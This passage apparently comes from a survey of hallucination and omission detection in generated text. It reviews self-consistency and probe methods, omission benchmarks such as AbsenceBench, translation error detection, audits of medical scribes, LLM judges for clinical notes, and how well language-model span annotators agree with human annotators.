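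Huidrom takes this as a sign that the second group's results were more accurate. That is possible, but the models and the second group may share a bias against template-based writing, and five averages are very little data. Counting repeated n-grams would have provided independent evidence about repetition.

### Methods that need no source

A chatbot's answer may have no source document to compare it with, so source-free detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model. SelfCheckGPT, for example, samples several more answers to the same question and measures whether they agree with the answer being checked. The idea is that a model will keep giving the same year for a museum's opening if it has learned the date, but its answers will vary if it hasn't.

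Agreement has to be about meaning, since "1987" and "It opened in 1987" are the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy handles this by first grouping answers that have the same meaning. It then applies the entropy measure that Shimorina and colleagues used for word order, extended to any number of groups. If *p*(*c*) is the share of probability that falls in group *c*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

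Suppose that, of ten equally probable answers, eight are 1987 and two are 1978. The entropy is 0.72. If they were spread evenly over five different years, it would be 2.32. A developer chooses an entropy threshold and treats answers with higher entropy as probable hallucinations.

If all ten answers gave 1978, the entropy would be zero and the detector would flag no error, even though the museum opened in 1987. Belikova and Rykov therefore describe consistency as only an indirect sign of factual support. A model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it every time.

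Developers can also look for hallucinations with probes, the small classifiers that De Negri and colleagues used to detect loops. They collect answers that people or another program have labelled as true or false, record the accompanying activations, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe then estimates the probability that each new answer is hallucinated. It needs only one answer, so it takes less compute than repeated sampling.

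A probe needs access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't provide for closed models. It is also often tied to one model and even to one of its layers. Some probes can read the activations of a second, open model as it processes the finished text, but Belikova and Rykov point out that these signals come from a different model and should not count as equivalent to those of the model that wrote the text.

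Huang and Lane did not test source-free methods that depend on the original model, so SHAM-Bench cannot show whether these methods work better or worse than those that compare the text with a source. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 17 datasets, is better suited to that question because its procedure includes generating the answers. Researchers can therefore compare detectors that use only the text with detectors that also use the model's probabilities or activations.

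## Planted omissions: can a detector notice what is missing?

SHAM-Bench relied on people marking hallucinated words in finished texts, but an omission leaves no words to mark. Both the label counts on Methodius and the entailment check by Dušek and Kasner could find omissions because each had a list of required content.

To test detectors on other kinds of text, researchers plant omissions by deleting something from a text they consider complete, so they know exactly what is missing. For example, someone could remove the sentence about closing on Mondays from a full description of the Quayside Museum. A good detector would report that the closing day is missing from the shortened text and report no omissions in the full one.

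Detecting omissions is a different task for different kinds of text. A copy of a poem has to repeat every line exactly, a translation conveys the same content in other words, and a doctor's note leaves out much of the consultation on purpose.

### Lines missing from a copy

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests the simplest case by showing language models an original document and a copy with about 10% of the elements removed, then asking them to list the missing ones. The 4,302 examples are poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). If the original is 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy is 117, 125, 129, the right answer is 121.

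The score is F1 because a model could get perfect recall by repeating the whole original. Only a tenth of that answer would be correct, so its F1 would be about 18%. The table shows four of the results. For the results in the last column, the team put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average F1 | Average with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
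| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 91.4% | 35.7% | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 58.7% | 29.0% | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2% | 45.0% | 31.3% | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The best average was 71.2%, on a task that a simple file-comparison program can solve perfectly. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that a model can copy out several lines in a row when the gap is long, but scattered gaps keep interrupting the copying.

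The last three models in the table were much better at finding insertions. When the team added lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, all three had an F1 of about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a program even to a reader who hasn't seen the original. A fairer test would swap the two documents, presenting the short one as the original and asking which lines the long one adds.

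Fu and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer model draws on other parts of a text. Attention looks up positions in the text, and a deleted line has no position in the copy. The improvement with markers fits this explanation. But a marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader, so the experiment does not establish that attention is the cause.

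Some of these scores are already out of date. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a format for making evaluations reproducible, reports results for Claude 4 Sonnet on 3,278 of the examples. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On pull requests it scored 23.4% in one set-up and 44.7% in another, so that result depends heavily on the set-up.

AbsenceBench supplies the original for comparison, so near-perfect scores on its poems do not show that models notice omissions in general. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review sets of acceptable answers, such as synonyms for a word, without seeing the complete set. When two answers were missing, the models recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time, yet they suggested about 1.1 unnecessary additions for each complete set. A more capable reviewer was more willing to add answers but no better at finding the missing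 ones. Image models have similar trouble. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), nine models released that year noticed 40% to 70% of the cases in which an object in a photograph lacked an essential part.

### Phrases missing from a translation

Comparing files doesn't work for translation, because the source and output share few words. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, used an ordinary translation model as a detector. Their method, contrastive conditioning, deletes phrases from the source. If the translation lacks a deleted phrase, the model should assign it a higher probability given the shortened source than given the full one.

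In one of their examples, an English sentence contains "after landing" but the German translation does not convey it. The method has four steps:

1. A parser analyses the English sentence, and the program picks out phrases that form a complete branch of the tree and contain a content word. "After landing" is one of them.
2. The program deletes each phrase in turn, which produces a set of shortened sources.
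3. The translation model calculates how probable the German sentence is given the full source and given each shortened source.
4. If the German sentence is more probable without "after landing" in the source, the program reports that phrase as omitted.

The score for a translation *Y* of a source *X* is the average log-probability of its tokens:

score(*Y* | *X*) = (1 / |*Y*|) Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *X*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎)

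Here |*Y*| is the number of tokens in the translation, and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ are the tokens before *yᵢ*. The program looks for additions by swapping the languages and deleting phrases from the translation.

Vamvas and Sennrich tested the method on real machine translations in which people had marked errors. They compared it with a detector they had trained on planted omissions and additions.

| Translation | Detector | Precision on omissions | Recall | F1 |
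|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Contrastive conditioning | 22.3% | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| English to German | Trained detector | 40.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Chinese to English | Contrastive conditioning | 25.8% | 62.0% | 36.5% |
| Chinese to English | Trained detector | 49.6% | 9.4% | 15.9% |

The trained detector did well on planted errors but found fewer than one in ten of the real omissions. Good results on planted errors may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can find real ones.

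Contrastive conditioning found more omissions, but most of its alarms were false. The table's scoring is also lenient, because it counts an alarm as correct if a person marked an omission anywhere in the same segment. When linguists checked the exact words the method had highlighted, they confirmed an omission for 36.3% of them in English–German and 13.8% in Chinese–English. Some of these were omissions that all three original annotators had missed.

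Additions were even harder to find than omissions, with F1 scores of 6.3% and 3.4%, which is the reverse of the AbsenceBench result. One reason is that additions were rare in the data, which lowers precision. Another is that the method doesn't have to search for a gap to find an omission, because the missing phrase is still in the source and the program can test it like any other. This works for translation because a translator should convey everything in the source, but on a summary the same method would report every sensible cut as an omission.

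### Omissions by medical note-writing systems

Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft a note for the clinician to sign. Biro, Handley and colleagues tested two commercial scribes for *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025) by having people read them 11 scripts based on real consultations. Medical residents found 127 errors in the 44 resulting notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. One note, for example, described an ear examination but left out which ear was examined.

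Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, checked notes from five digital scribes against lists of key facts for 14 simulated consultations. On average, 76.3% of the errors were omissions. Two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. Checking against lists of key facts may have raised the share of omissions, because this method is better at finding missing content than unexpected additions.

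Omission was also the most common error in everyday clinical use, as Taylor, Jost and colleagues found in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026). Physicians reviewed 356 drafts from their own consultations and reported omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. However, they rated 9 of the 41 hallucinations as a serious risk to the patient if uncorrected, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions.

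Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found a much lower share. They audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes, and omissions made up 23.1% of the errors they confirmed. Language models proposed the errors, and other models tried to refute them. One reviewing model upheld 9.3% of a sample of proposed errors under the strict instruction used for the audit, and 79.0% under a lenient one.

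Under the strict standard, the reviewers upheld 6.1% of the proposed omissions and 24.6% of the proposed fabrications, presumably because it is easier to argue that a missing detail did not matter. The studies' results are closer when we count notes instead of errors. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor and colleagues reported 18%.

### Building notes with one known omission

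A clinic that wanted to catch these omissions automatically would probably use an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the audit. For the test, they needed notes with exactly one known error.

Public collections of consultations include notes written by clinicians, and researchers often treat these as references. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one. Missing facts made up 56% of the British discrepancies. Other notes turned a guess into a certainty. For example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Clinicians may have had good reason to leave out some of the missing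 facts, but a program that used these notes as references would overlook any omission the clinician had also made.

The team therefore built its answer key from the transcripts. A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing a note, and supported each required fact with a quotation. Three other model calls checked the list for unsupported facts, trivia or important gaps, and information from outside the transcript. The team tested the procedure on consultations it had written itself. In the 27 that passed the checks, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts the writers had listed.

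Fox and colleagues used these lists to fill the gaps in the clinicians' notes and then removed one fact from a copy of each completed note. This was hard because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely. In most of the others, the note still conveyed the fact or no longer read naturally.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with an intact note and a copy containing one error. The main tests use 495 of them, 202 with added or altered content and 293 with an omission. The omitted fact is entirely gone in 150 of the omission pairs, a fragment of it remains in 86, and the note restates it elsewhere in 57.

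The team also graded the facts by importance, because a missing allergy matters more than a missing hobby. Two language models grading without written criteria had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.177, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With a written rubric, two models reached 0.662. The rubric may not account for all of the improvement, because the two tests used different pairs of models and different sets of facts.

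Agreement between models does not show that clinicians would agree with them. A physician on the team graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades and gave the same grade to 14. An outside clinician used the rubric on 12 errors from the companion audit and matched the existing grade on 9. All the disagreements were by one grade. These samples are small, but they suggest a rubric can make judgments of importance fairly consistent.

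### Eight ways of asking a judge

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model. The designs combined three choices: whether the judge checked the note only for support in the transcript or also for completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the team asked it once or asked it eight times and averaged the answers.

In the paired test, a judge earned one point for scoring the flawed note below the intact one and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.50. The table shows four of the designs. Its last two columns give the share of single notes each judge flagged.

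| Judge's task and answer | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, score, asked eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
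| Support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight designs, the paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Ties were common. In omission pairs, the best design scored the flawed note lower than the other note 43% of the time, the same 41% of the time, and higher 16% of the time.

The paired test is easier than real use, where no intact note is available for comparison. On single notes, asking about completeness made the yes-or-no judges flag more notes of every kind. They caught about 40% of the notes with an omission but also wrongly flagged about 32% of the intact notes.

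Changing the wording of the prompt did little to improve detection. One judge, taken from the team's commercial product, was instructed that "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting that line did not help. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of intact notes.

The choice of model mattered more. A Gemini model, asked only once with the last prompt in the table, caught about 20% of the omissions and flagged between 0.9% and 3.6% of intact notes. It was still much better at finding added or altered content than omissions. Some of the improvement may come from reasoning, because the Gemini model had to reason before answering and the GPT model did not do so in these tests.

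People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and factual mistakes. That study involved a different task, and Fox and colleagues did not test people on the notes in their own study.

### Listing the facts before checking the note

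A judge can answer "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" much more easily than "Is anything missing?", because the first question names a specific fact to look for. Fox and colleagues therefore tried listing facts first and checking each one against the note.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) had already used this approach to score medical summaries. Its program lists the facts in a conversation between a patient and a clinician, finds those that the summary omits and adds up the penalties. Each critical fact omitted adds 1 point to the penalty, each important one 0.5 and any other 0.1. In one example, the summary for a tired and dizzy patient scores 1.8 because it omits her low haemoglobin (1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and three minor facts (0.1 each), including a trip to Vermont.

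A minor fact can matter if it is the only clue to a diagnosis. Eating iceberg lettuce is usually irrelevant, for example, but it could be the only sign pointing to a *Listeria* infection. MED-OMIT therefore groups facts that suggest the same underlying cause, and gives each fact in a group *S* a uniqueness penalty of 1/|*S*|. A fact alone in its group gets 1, while one of four gets 0.25. The total for a summary is

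Σ max(*i*(*f*), *u*(*f*))

over all omitted facts *f*, where *i* is the importance penalty and *u* the highest uniqueness penalty. Three doctors reviewed 330 of the facts, and Schumacher and colleagues report broad agreement with the program.

Fox and colleagues' first method, a pipeline, turns such a list into a decision about each note:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
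2. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. A model checks each fact against the note and answers that it is fully present, partly present or absent. The pipeline then looks again at any fact it judged absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if at least one critical fact is absent.

The last step matters because a single omission barely changes the average. In one set of notes, average coverage of the listed facts was 95.3% for intact notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. A coverage threshold caught 7.6% of these omissions, while the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

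The second method puts the same procedure into one prompt. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote the instructions, which tell the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. At first the prompt did no better than the others, because the team allowed the judge only a short answer and no reasoning. When allowed to reason, the judge gave most intact notes 10 out of 10, so the team could flag any note that scored lower. The results below use the majority verdict of three runs.

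| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired score on added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| What the clinician receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

Both methods miss most omissions, but at these false-alarm rates they find far more than the eight original designs did. The single prompt finds more omissions and costs less. The pipeline's alarms are more useful, because a clinician can check a named allergy much faster than a whole note. However, the pipeline needs a separate hallucination detector, since an invented fact does not remove any of the listed facts.

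Further tests on 151 of the pairs suggest that the list accounts for only part of the benefit. An ordinary judge had a paired score of 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the pipeline's list raised this to 0.634, and reasoning alone raised it to 0.670. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786.

The pipeline resembles the procedure that created the benchmark, which could give it an unfair advantage. But another fact-listing method with different prompts scored 0.801 on the same pairs, about as well as the pipeline, so the advantage does not depend on the pipeline's own prompts. The team's physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation software and chose both flagging rules after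 seeing some of the results, so evidence from people without a stake in the outcome would be stronger.

### Facts that the note states elsewhere

Neither method can reliably find an omission if the fact appears somewhere else in the note. Suppose the examination section of a note omits the finding that the patient's abdomen is tender, but the assessment still lists the tenderness as evidence of an inflamed gallbladder. The note will correctly pass a check for whether it records the tenderness. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged 4 (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

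Whether these should count as omissions depends on what the note is for. The note as a whole still mentions the tenderness, but someone who reads only the examination section will miss it. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would require a list of what belongs in each one.

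If the 57 notes did not count as omissions, the pipeline would have caught 72 of the remaining 236 (31%) and the single prompt 104 (44%).

### Thresholds on real notes

Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes. The audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | 51.7% | 85.1% |
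| Notes without a confirmed error flagged | 22.4% | 44.2% |

On real notes, both methods caught more omissions than on the benchmark, but their false-alarm rates were seven to eight times as high. Each benchmark note lacks one fact on purpose, while a real note often lacks several. The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts absent per real note and 1.1 per benchmark note. Some of the false alarms may also be real omissions, because the audit's strict reviewers rejected most of the omissions that other models proposed.

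After the team chose a new threshold on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the confirmed omissions and flagged 5.2% of the notes without confirmed errors. The team did not adjust the pipeline this way, but the pipeline's alarms were often specific enough to be useful. It flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them an alarm identified the same missing fact as the audit.

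## Language models compared with human error annotators

The clinical judges only had to decide whether a note was missing something. A full error analysis lists every error in a text, with its location, its type and preferably the reason it is wrong. A developer can now get such an analysis from a general language model by giving it the instructions that human annotators receive. Researchers have tested these models mainly by measuring how closely they agree with human annotators.

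### Turning annotation guidelines into a prompt

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) give the model the source data, the text to check, a numbered list of error categories and guidelines. They use six categories for texts written from data.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Contradictory | The data contradict the statement |
| Not checkable | The data cannot confirm the statement |
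| Misleading | The statement is true but leaves out something important or distorts the context |
| Incoherent | The phrasing is unnatural or does not fit the rest of the text |
| Repetitive | The text has already stated the fact |
| Other | Any other problem |

The guidelines settle borderline cases. For example, a forecast of 11°C is acceptable if the data give 10.71°C. Annotators should ignore subjective remarks such as "a lightweight smartphone", mark whole facts rather than single words, and skip anything they are unsure about.

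The model answers in JSON, a structured format that a program can read. For the invented café in the museum description, an entry might look like this:

```
{"reason": "The record does not mention a café.",
 "text": "rooftop café",
 "type": 1}
```

The number stands for a category, here "not checkable". The reason comes first, so the model has to explain the problem before it marks anything. A program then locates the quoted words in the text. If the model finds no errors, it returns an empty list.

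### Scoring two sets of marked spans

Two annotators rarely mark exactly the same characters, so Kasner and colleagues give partial credit for overlap. If the model marks *m* spans and a person marks *n*, then

precision = (1/*m*) Σ (shared characters / characters in the model's span)

recall = (1/*n*) Σ (shared characters / characters in the person's span)

The first sum runs over the model's spans and the second over the person's. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as before. The "soft" version counts shared characters regardless of category, while the "hard" version counts them only if both annotators chose the same category.

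Suppose a system writes "The museum opened in 1989 and has a rooftop café", although the record gives 1987 and mentions no café.

| Annotator | Wrong year | Invented café |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "1989" (4 characters), contradictory | "a rooftop café" (14 characters), not checkable |
| Model | "opened in 1989" (14 characters), contradictory | "rooftop café" (12 characters), contradictory |

The model's first span shares 4 of its 14 characters with the person's, and its second shares all 12. The soft precision is therefore (4/14 + 12/12)/2, or 0.64. The soft recall is (4/4 + 12/14)/2, or 0.93. The hard version gives no credit for the café span because the model and the person put it in different categories.

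| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap counts as a match | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soft character overlap | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Hard character overlap | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

An editor would find both errors using either set of marks, but the F1 score can range from 0.22 to 1.00. A low score may mean only that the annotators chose different boundaries or labels.

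### Six models on three tasks

Kasner and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 (the 70-billion-parameter version), o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The last three reason before answering. The models annotated three groups of texts that people had already annotated. Crowdworkers had annotated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports written from data. Professional translators had annotated translations from English into nine languages, and experts had annotated news articles containing propaganda techniques.

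| Task | Texts | Categories | Soft F1 with people | Hard F1 with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts written from data | 1,200 | 6 | 0.35–0.46 | 0.18–0.33 |
| Translations | 2,854 | 2 (major and minor errors) | 0.26–0.37 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Propaganda | 100 | 18 | 0.17–0.34 | 0.05–0.14 |

The team calls this moderate agreement. People did not agree closely with each other either. When seven of the researchers annotated the same 12 texts, their average F1 was 0.44. On the texts written from data, o3-mini, Claude and Gemini mostly matched the agreement between two crowdworkers. All the crowdworkers were among the 50 of 230 candidates who had passed a test.

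Some models marked errors in too many translations. The translators found no errors in 66% of the translations, but Llama left only 6% unmarked and Gemini 50%.

In a trial on 84 texts, removing the guidelines lowered Llama's hard F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek's from 0.25 to 0.20. Telling Llama to think step by step lowered its score to 0.09, because its reasoning led it to leave real errors unmarked. Adding five worked examples improved Llama's results but worsened DeepSeek's.

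Models were also much cheaper. Annotating 1,000 of the texts written from data cost about $3.60 with o3-mini and $500 with crowdworkers. The model took 22 seconds per text, while the crowdworkers took 129 seconds even though they did not have to write down reasons.

The researchers then checked individual annotations without knowing which model had produced each one. They judged 49.5% of 216 model annotations correct, half of them from the propaganda task. For crowdworkers, the figure was 45.3% of 108 annotations, all from the texts written from data. The table compares people and models only on those texts.

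| Researchers' verdict | Models | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 49 |
| Partly correct | 14 | 4 |
| Real problem, wrong category | 13 | 17 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 |

The three reasoning models were right in 33 of 54 cases and the other three in 19 of 54, a large difference that the average doesn't show. The researchers sampled equally from every category, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. They also checked only what the annotators had marked, so the results don't cover errors that everyone missed.

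The model annotations that the researchers judged correct had only a 24% character overlap with the crowdworkers' annotations when the error categories had to match, and 51% when they did not. A model can therefore annotate errors correctly and still get a low F1 score.

Models mostly confused related categories, for example by labelling a contradictory statement incoherent. They also used a narrower range of categories than people did. Some mistakes were less defensible, such as annotations that wrongly described the data as having no wind speeds. GPT-4o also occasionally marked a passage as wrong while explaining that it was right.

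None of the six categories covers a plain omission. "Misleading" applies only if the missing fact distorts what remains, so an annotator could not record that the museum text lacks the closing day. Kasner and colleagues consider span marking poorly suited to omissions and recommend combining it with another method.

### Agreement on individual types of translation error

Translation researchers record omissions. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme, annotators mark each error and give it a category and severity. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is simpler. Annotators mark only the span and severity of each error, and use a special label for missing content.

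Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B with human annotators on both schemes. The table gives F1 scores for English–German and Chinese–English translations from 2023, which people had annotated in three independent rounds. In every row except the first, two spans match only if they overlap and have the same category.

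| Error | Two people | Models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.11–0.21 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0 |

A match in this test requires only one shared character, so differences in boundaries cannot explain why people reached only 0.51. They agreed about as well on omissions as on mistranslations, which suggests that they can annotate omissions reasonably consistently if the scheme includes them.

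The models varied most on omissions, where Gemini scored 0.30 and the other three scored between 0.06 and 0.15. Gemini ran with its default settings, whereas the team switched off reasoning in two of the other models and set it to low in the third, so the results may understate what those three can do.

In the last two rows, we can conclude little from the models' zeros on currency formats, because the human annotators hardly agreed with each other about these errors. The annotators agreed somewhat more often on untranslated text, so the models probably missed real errors there.

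Agreement was also lower for minor errors than for major ones. For major errors, agreement was 0.45 between people and 0.31 to 0.43 between models and people. For minor errors, the figures were 0.33 and 0.12 to 0.17. As translation systems improve, more of their remaining errors are minor, so annotation gets harder for models when developers most need to distinguish between good systems.

Agreement was lower on a larger collection of web texts in 70 language pairs. Two people reached 0.36 on errors of any type, and the models reached 0.23 to 0.33. On omissions, the two people reached 0.24 and the models reached 0.02 to 0.20.

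### Pointing to the right words

Almaghout and colleagues asked the models to quote each error and give its start and end positions in the text. For every model, at least 80% of the positions did not match the quoted words, so the team ignored the positions and searched for the first occurrence of each quotation. This can select the wrong place if the same words occur twice.

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared three ways for a model to indicate a span.

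| Strategy | Answer for "The museum opened 1987 in." | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | `The museum opened <error>1987 in</error>.` | The model has to copy the whole text |
| Indexing | Characters 19 to 25 | Models count characters badly |
| Matching | `"1987 in"` | The quotation may be inexact or occur more than once |

Language models process text in tokens, not characters, so they have no direct access to character positions. They also tend to correct text as they copy it. If a model quotes "1987 in" as "in 1987", searching the original text for the quotation will not locate the error.

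Semin and colleagues tried several remedies on four open models:

- **Printing the positions in the text.** Each word comes with the number of its first character, so the model can read the position and does not need to count. On finding names of people and places, this raised Llama 3.3's hard F1 from 27.7% to 70.0%. Simple matching still did better, at 81.7%.
- **Asking which occurrence the model means.** The model adds a number to its quotation, for example to show that it means the second "the". On an artificial task with many repeated phrases, Llama's score rose from 48.5% to 86.5%. There was no clear benefit on translation errors, where most spans are unique.
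- **Restricting the quotation.** The team's own method, LogitMatch, lets the model begin a quotation with any token from the text. After that, it permits only tokens that continue the same passage, or a closing quotation mark. The quotation is therefore always an exact copy. This needs access to the model's token probabilities while it writes.

Tagging was the most consistent strategy overall, but it produces the longest answers because the model repeats the entire text.

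On translation errors, however, scores were low whatever the strategy. The best model, Gemma 4, scored 7.9% with plain positions and 14.2% with tags. Every text in this test contained at least one error, so false alarms on perfect translations cannot explain the low scores. Most of the disagreement with human annotators must come from which words the models mark as wrong or what severity they assign to the errors.

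### Span detection at WMT25

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition in which programs mark translation errors. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which covered 16 language pairs. For 14 of them, a second person had annotated the same translations, so the organisers could score that person's annotations in the same way as the programs' output.

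The competitors already had ways to avoid marking errors in the wrong place. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) trained a Gemma 3 model to add neighbouring words to a quotation until it was unique. *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs* (Yeom, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) had OpenAI's o3 insert numbered tags, with an empty pair marking where something was missing.

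The main score was character-level F1, with half credit for errors marked with the wrong severity. GemSpanEval had the highest average of the submitted systems, 13.5% across all 16 language pairs.

| Language pairs | Second person | GemSpanEval |
|---|---|---|
| English–Maasai | 93.4% | 35.4% |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.0% | 20.6% |
| English–Ukrainian | 36.9% | 4.1% |
| English–Japanese | 12.0% | 5.9% |
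| Average of the 14 pairs | 40.0% | 13.0% |

Lavie and colleagues give the second person's average as 47.5%, but their scores for the individual pairs average 40.0%. People do much better than the program by either figure.

The human average depends heavily on a few language pairs with very bad translations. Many of the Maasai translations were so poor that annotators marked them from beginning to end. Systems often translated into the wrong variety of Arabic, mixed languages in Bhojpuri, or used the wrong alphabet for Serbian. Two people who each mark an entire text will agree almost perfectly. Without these four pairs, the human average is much lower, but GemSpanEval is still far behind, with 10.1% against 27.1% for the second person.

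The method of averaging also changes which automatic system scores highest. The main score pools the characters of all the translations, so long errors count most. If each translation has equal weight, the entry by Yeom and colleagues scores 30.3% and GemSpanEval 13.5%. The second human annotator leads on this measure too, with 71.6%.

### What low agreement can mean

A model's labels may differ from a person's because the model detects errors poorly, the error categories are vague, or the person made mistakes. Some of the experiments can distinguish these causes, which an F1 score cannot do.

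The clearest evidence that models can be weak detectors comes from translations into Egyptian Arabic. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions said to score such translations zero. People did so consistently, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores, so their alpha with people was negative. Vague instructions or careless annotators cannot explain this result. Planted errors, such as the facts removed from clinical notes, also help rule out these explanations because the right answer does not depend on an annotator's judgment.

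In the English–Hindi and English–Thai web texts, the human annotators were more likely to be at fault than the model. Alpha between the two rounds of human annotation was close to zero or negative, and Gemini agreed with one round much more than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using models in this way to find suspect annotations. The result does not prove which round was wrong, so someone fluent in the language still has to check the annotations.

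A model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other is not necessarily a good annotator, because human agreement may be low. On quality scores for the web texts, Gemini agreed with people significantly more than they agreed with each other in 25 of the 70 language pairs. Twenty of those 25 were among the 32 pairs without English, where people agreed least.

Agreement can also be low when each annotator correctly marks an error that the other misses. In an example from Kasner and colleagues, the Spanish translation of "Kari nodded, a sad glint in her light blue eyes" contains "nodó", which is not the Spanish for "nodded", and "deslumbramiento", which means a dazzling glare. The translator marked "nodó" as a major error, and o3-mini marked "deslumbramiento triste". The two spans do not overlap, so they contribute nothing to F1.

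A reviewer can detect such cases by judging all the spans that either annotator marked, without knowing who marked them. Kasner and colleagues' check, in which people made the judgments, came close to this and showed that crowdworkers were wrong about as often as models. Huang and Lane's recheck of SHAM-Bench also pointed to faulty human labels, but it relied on another language model.

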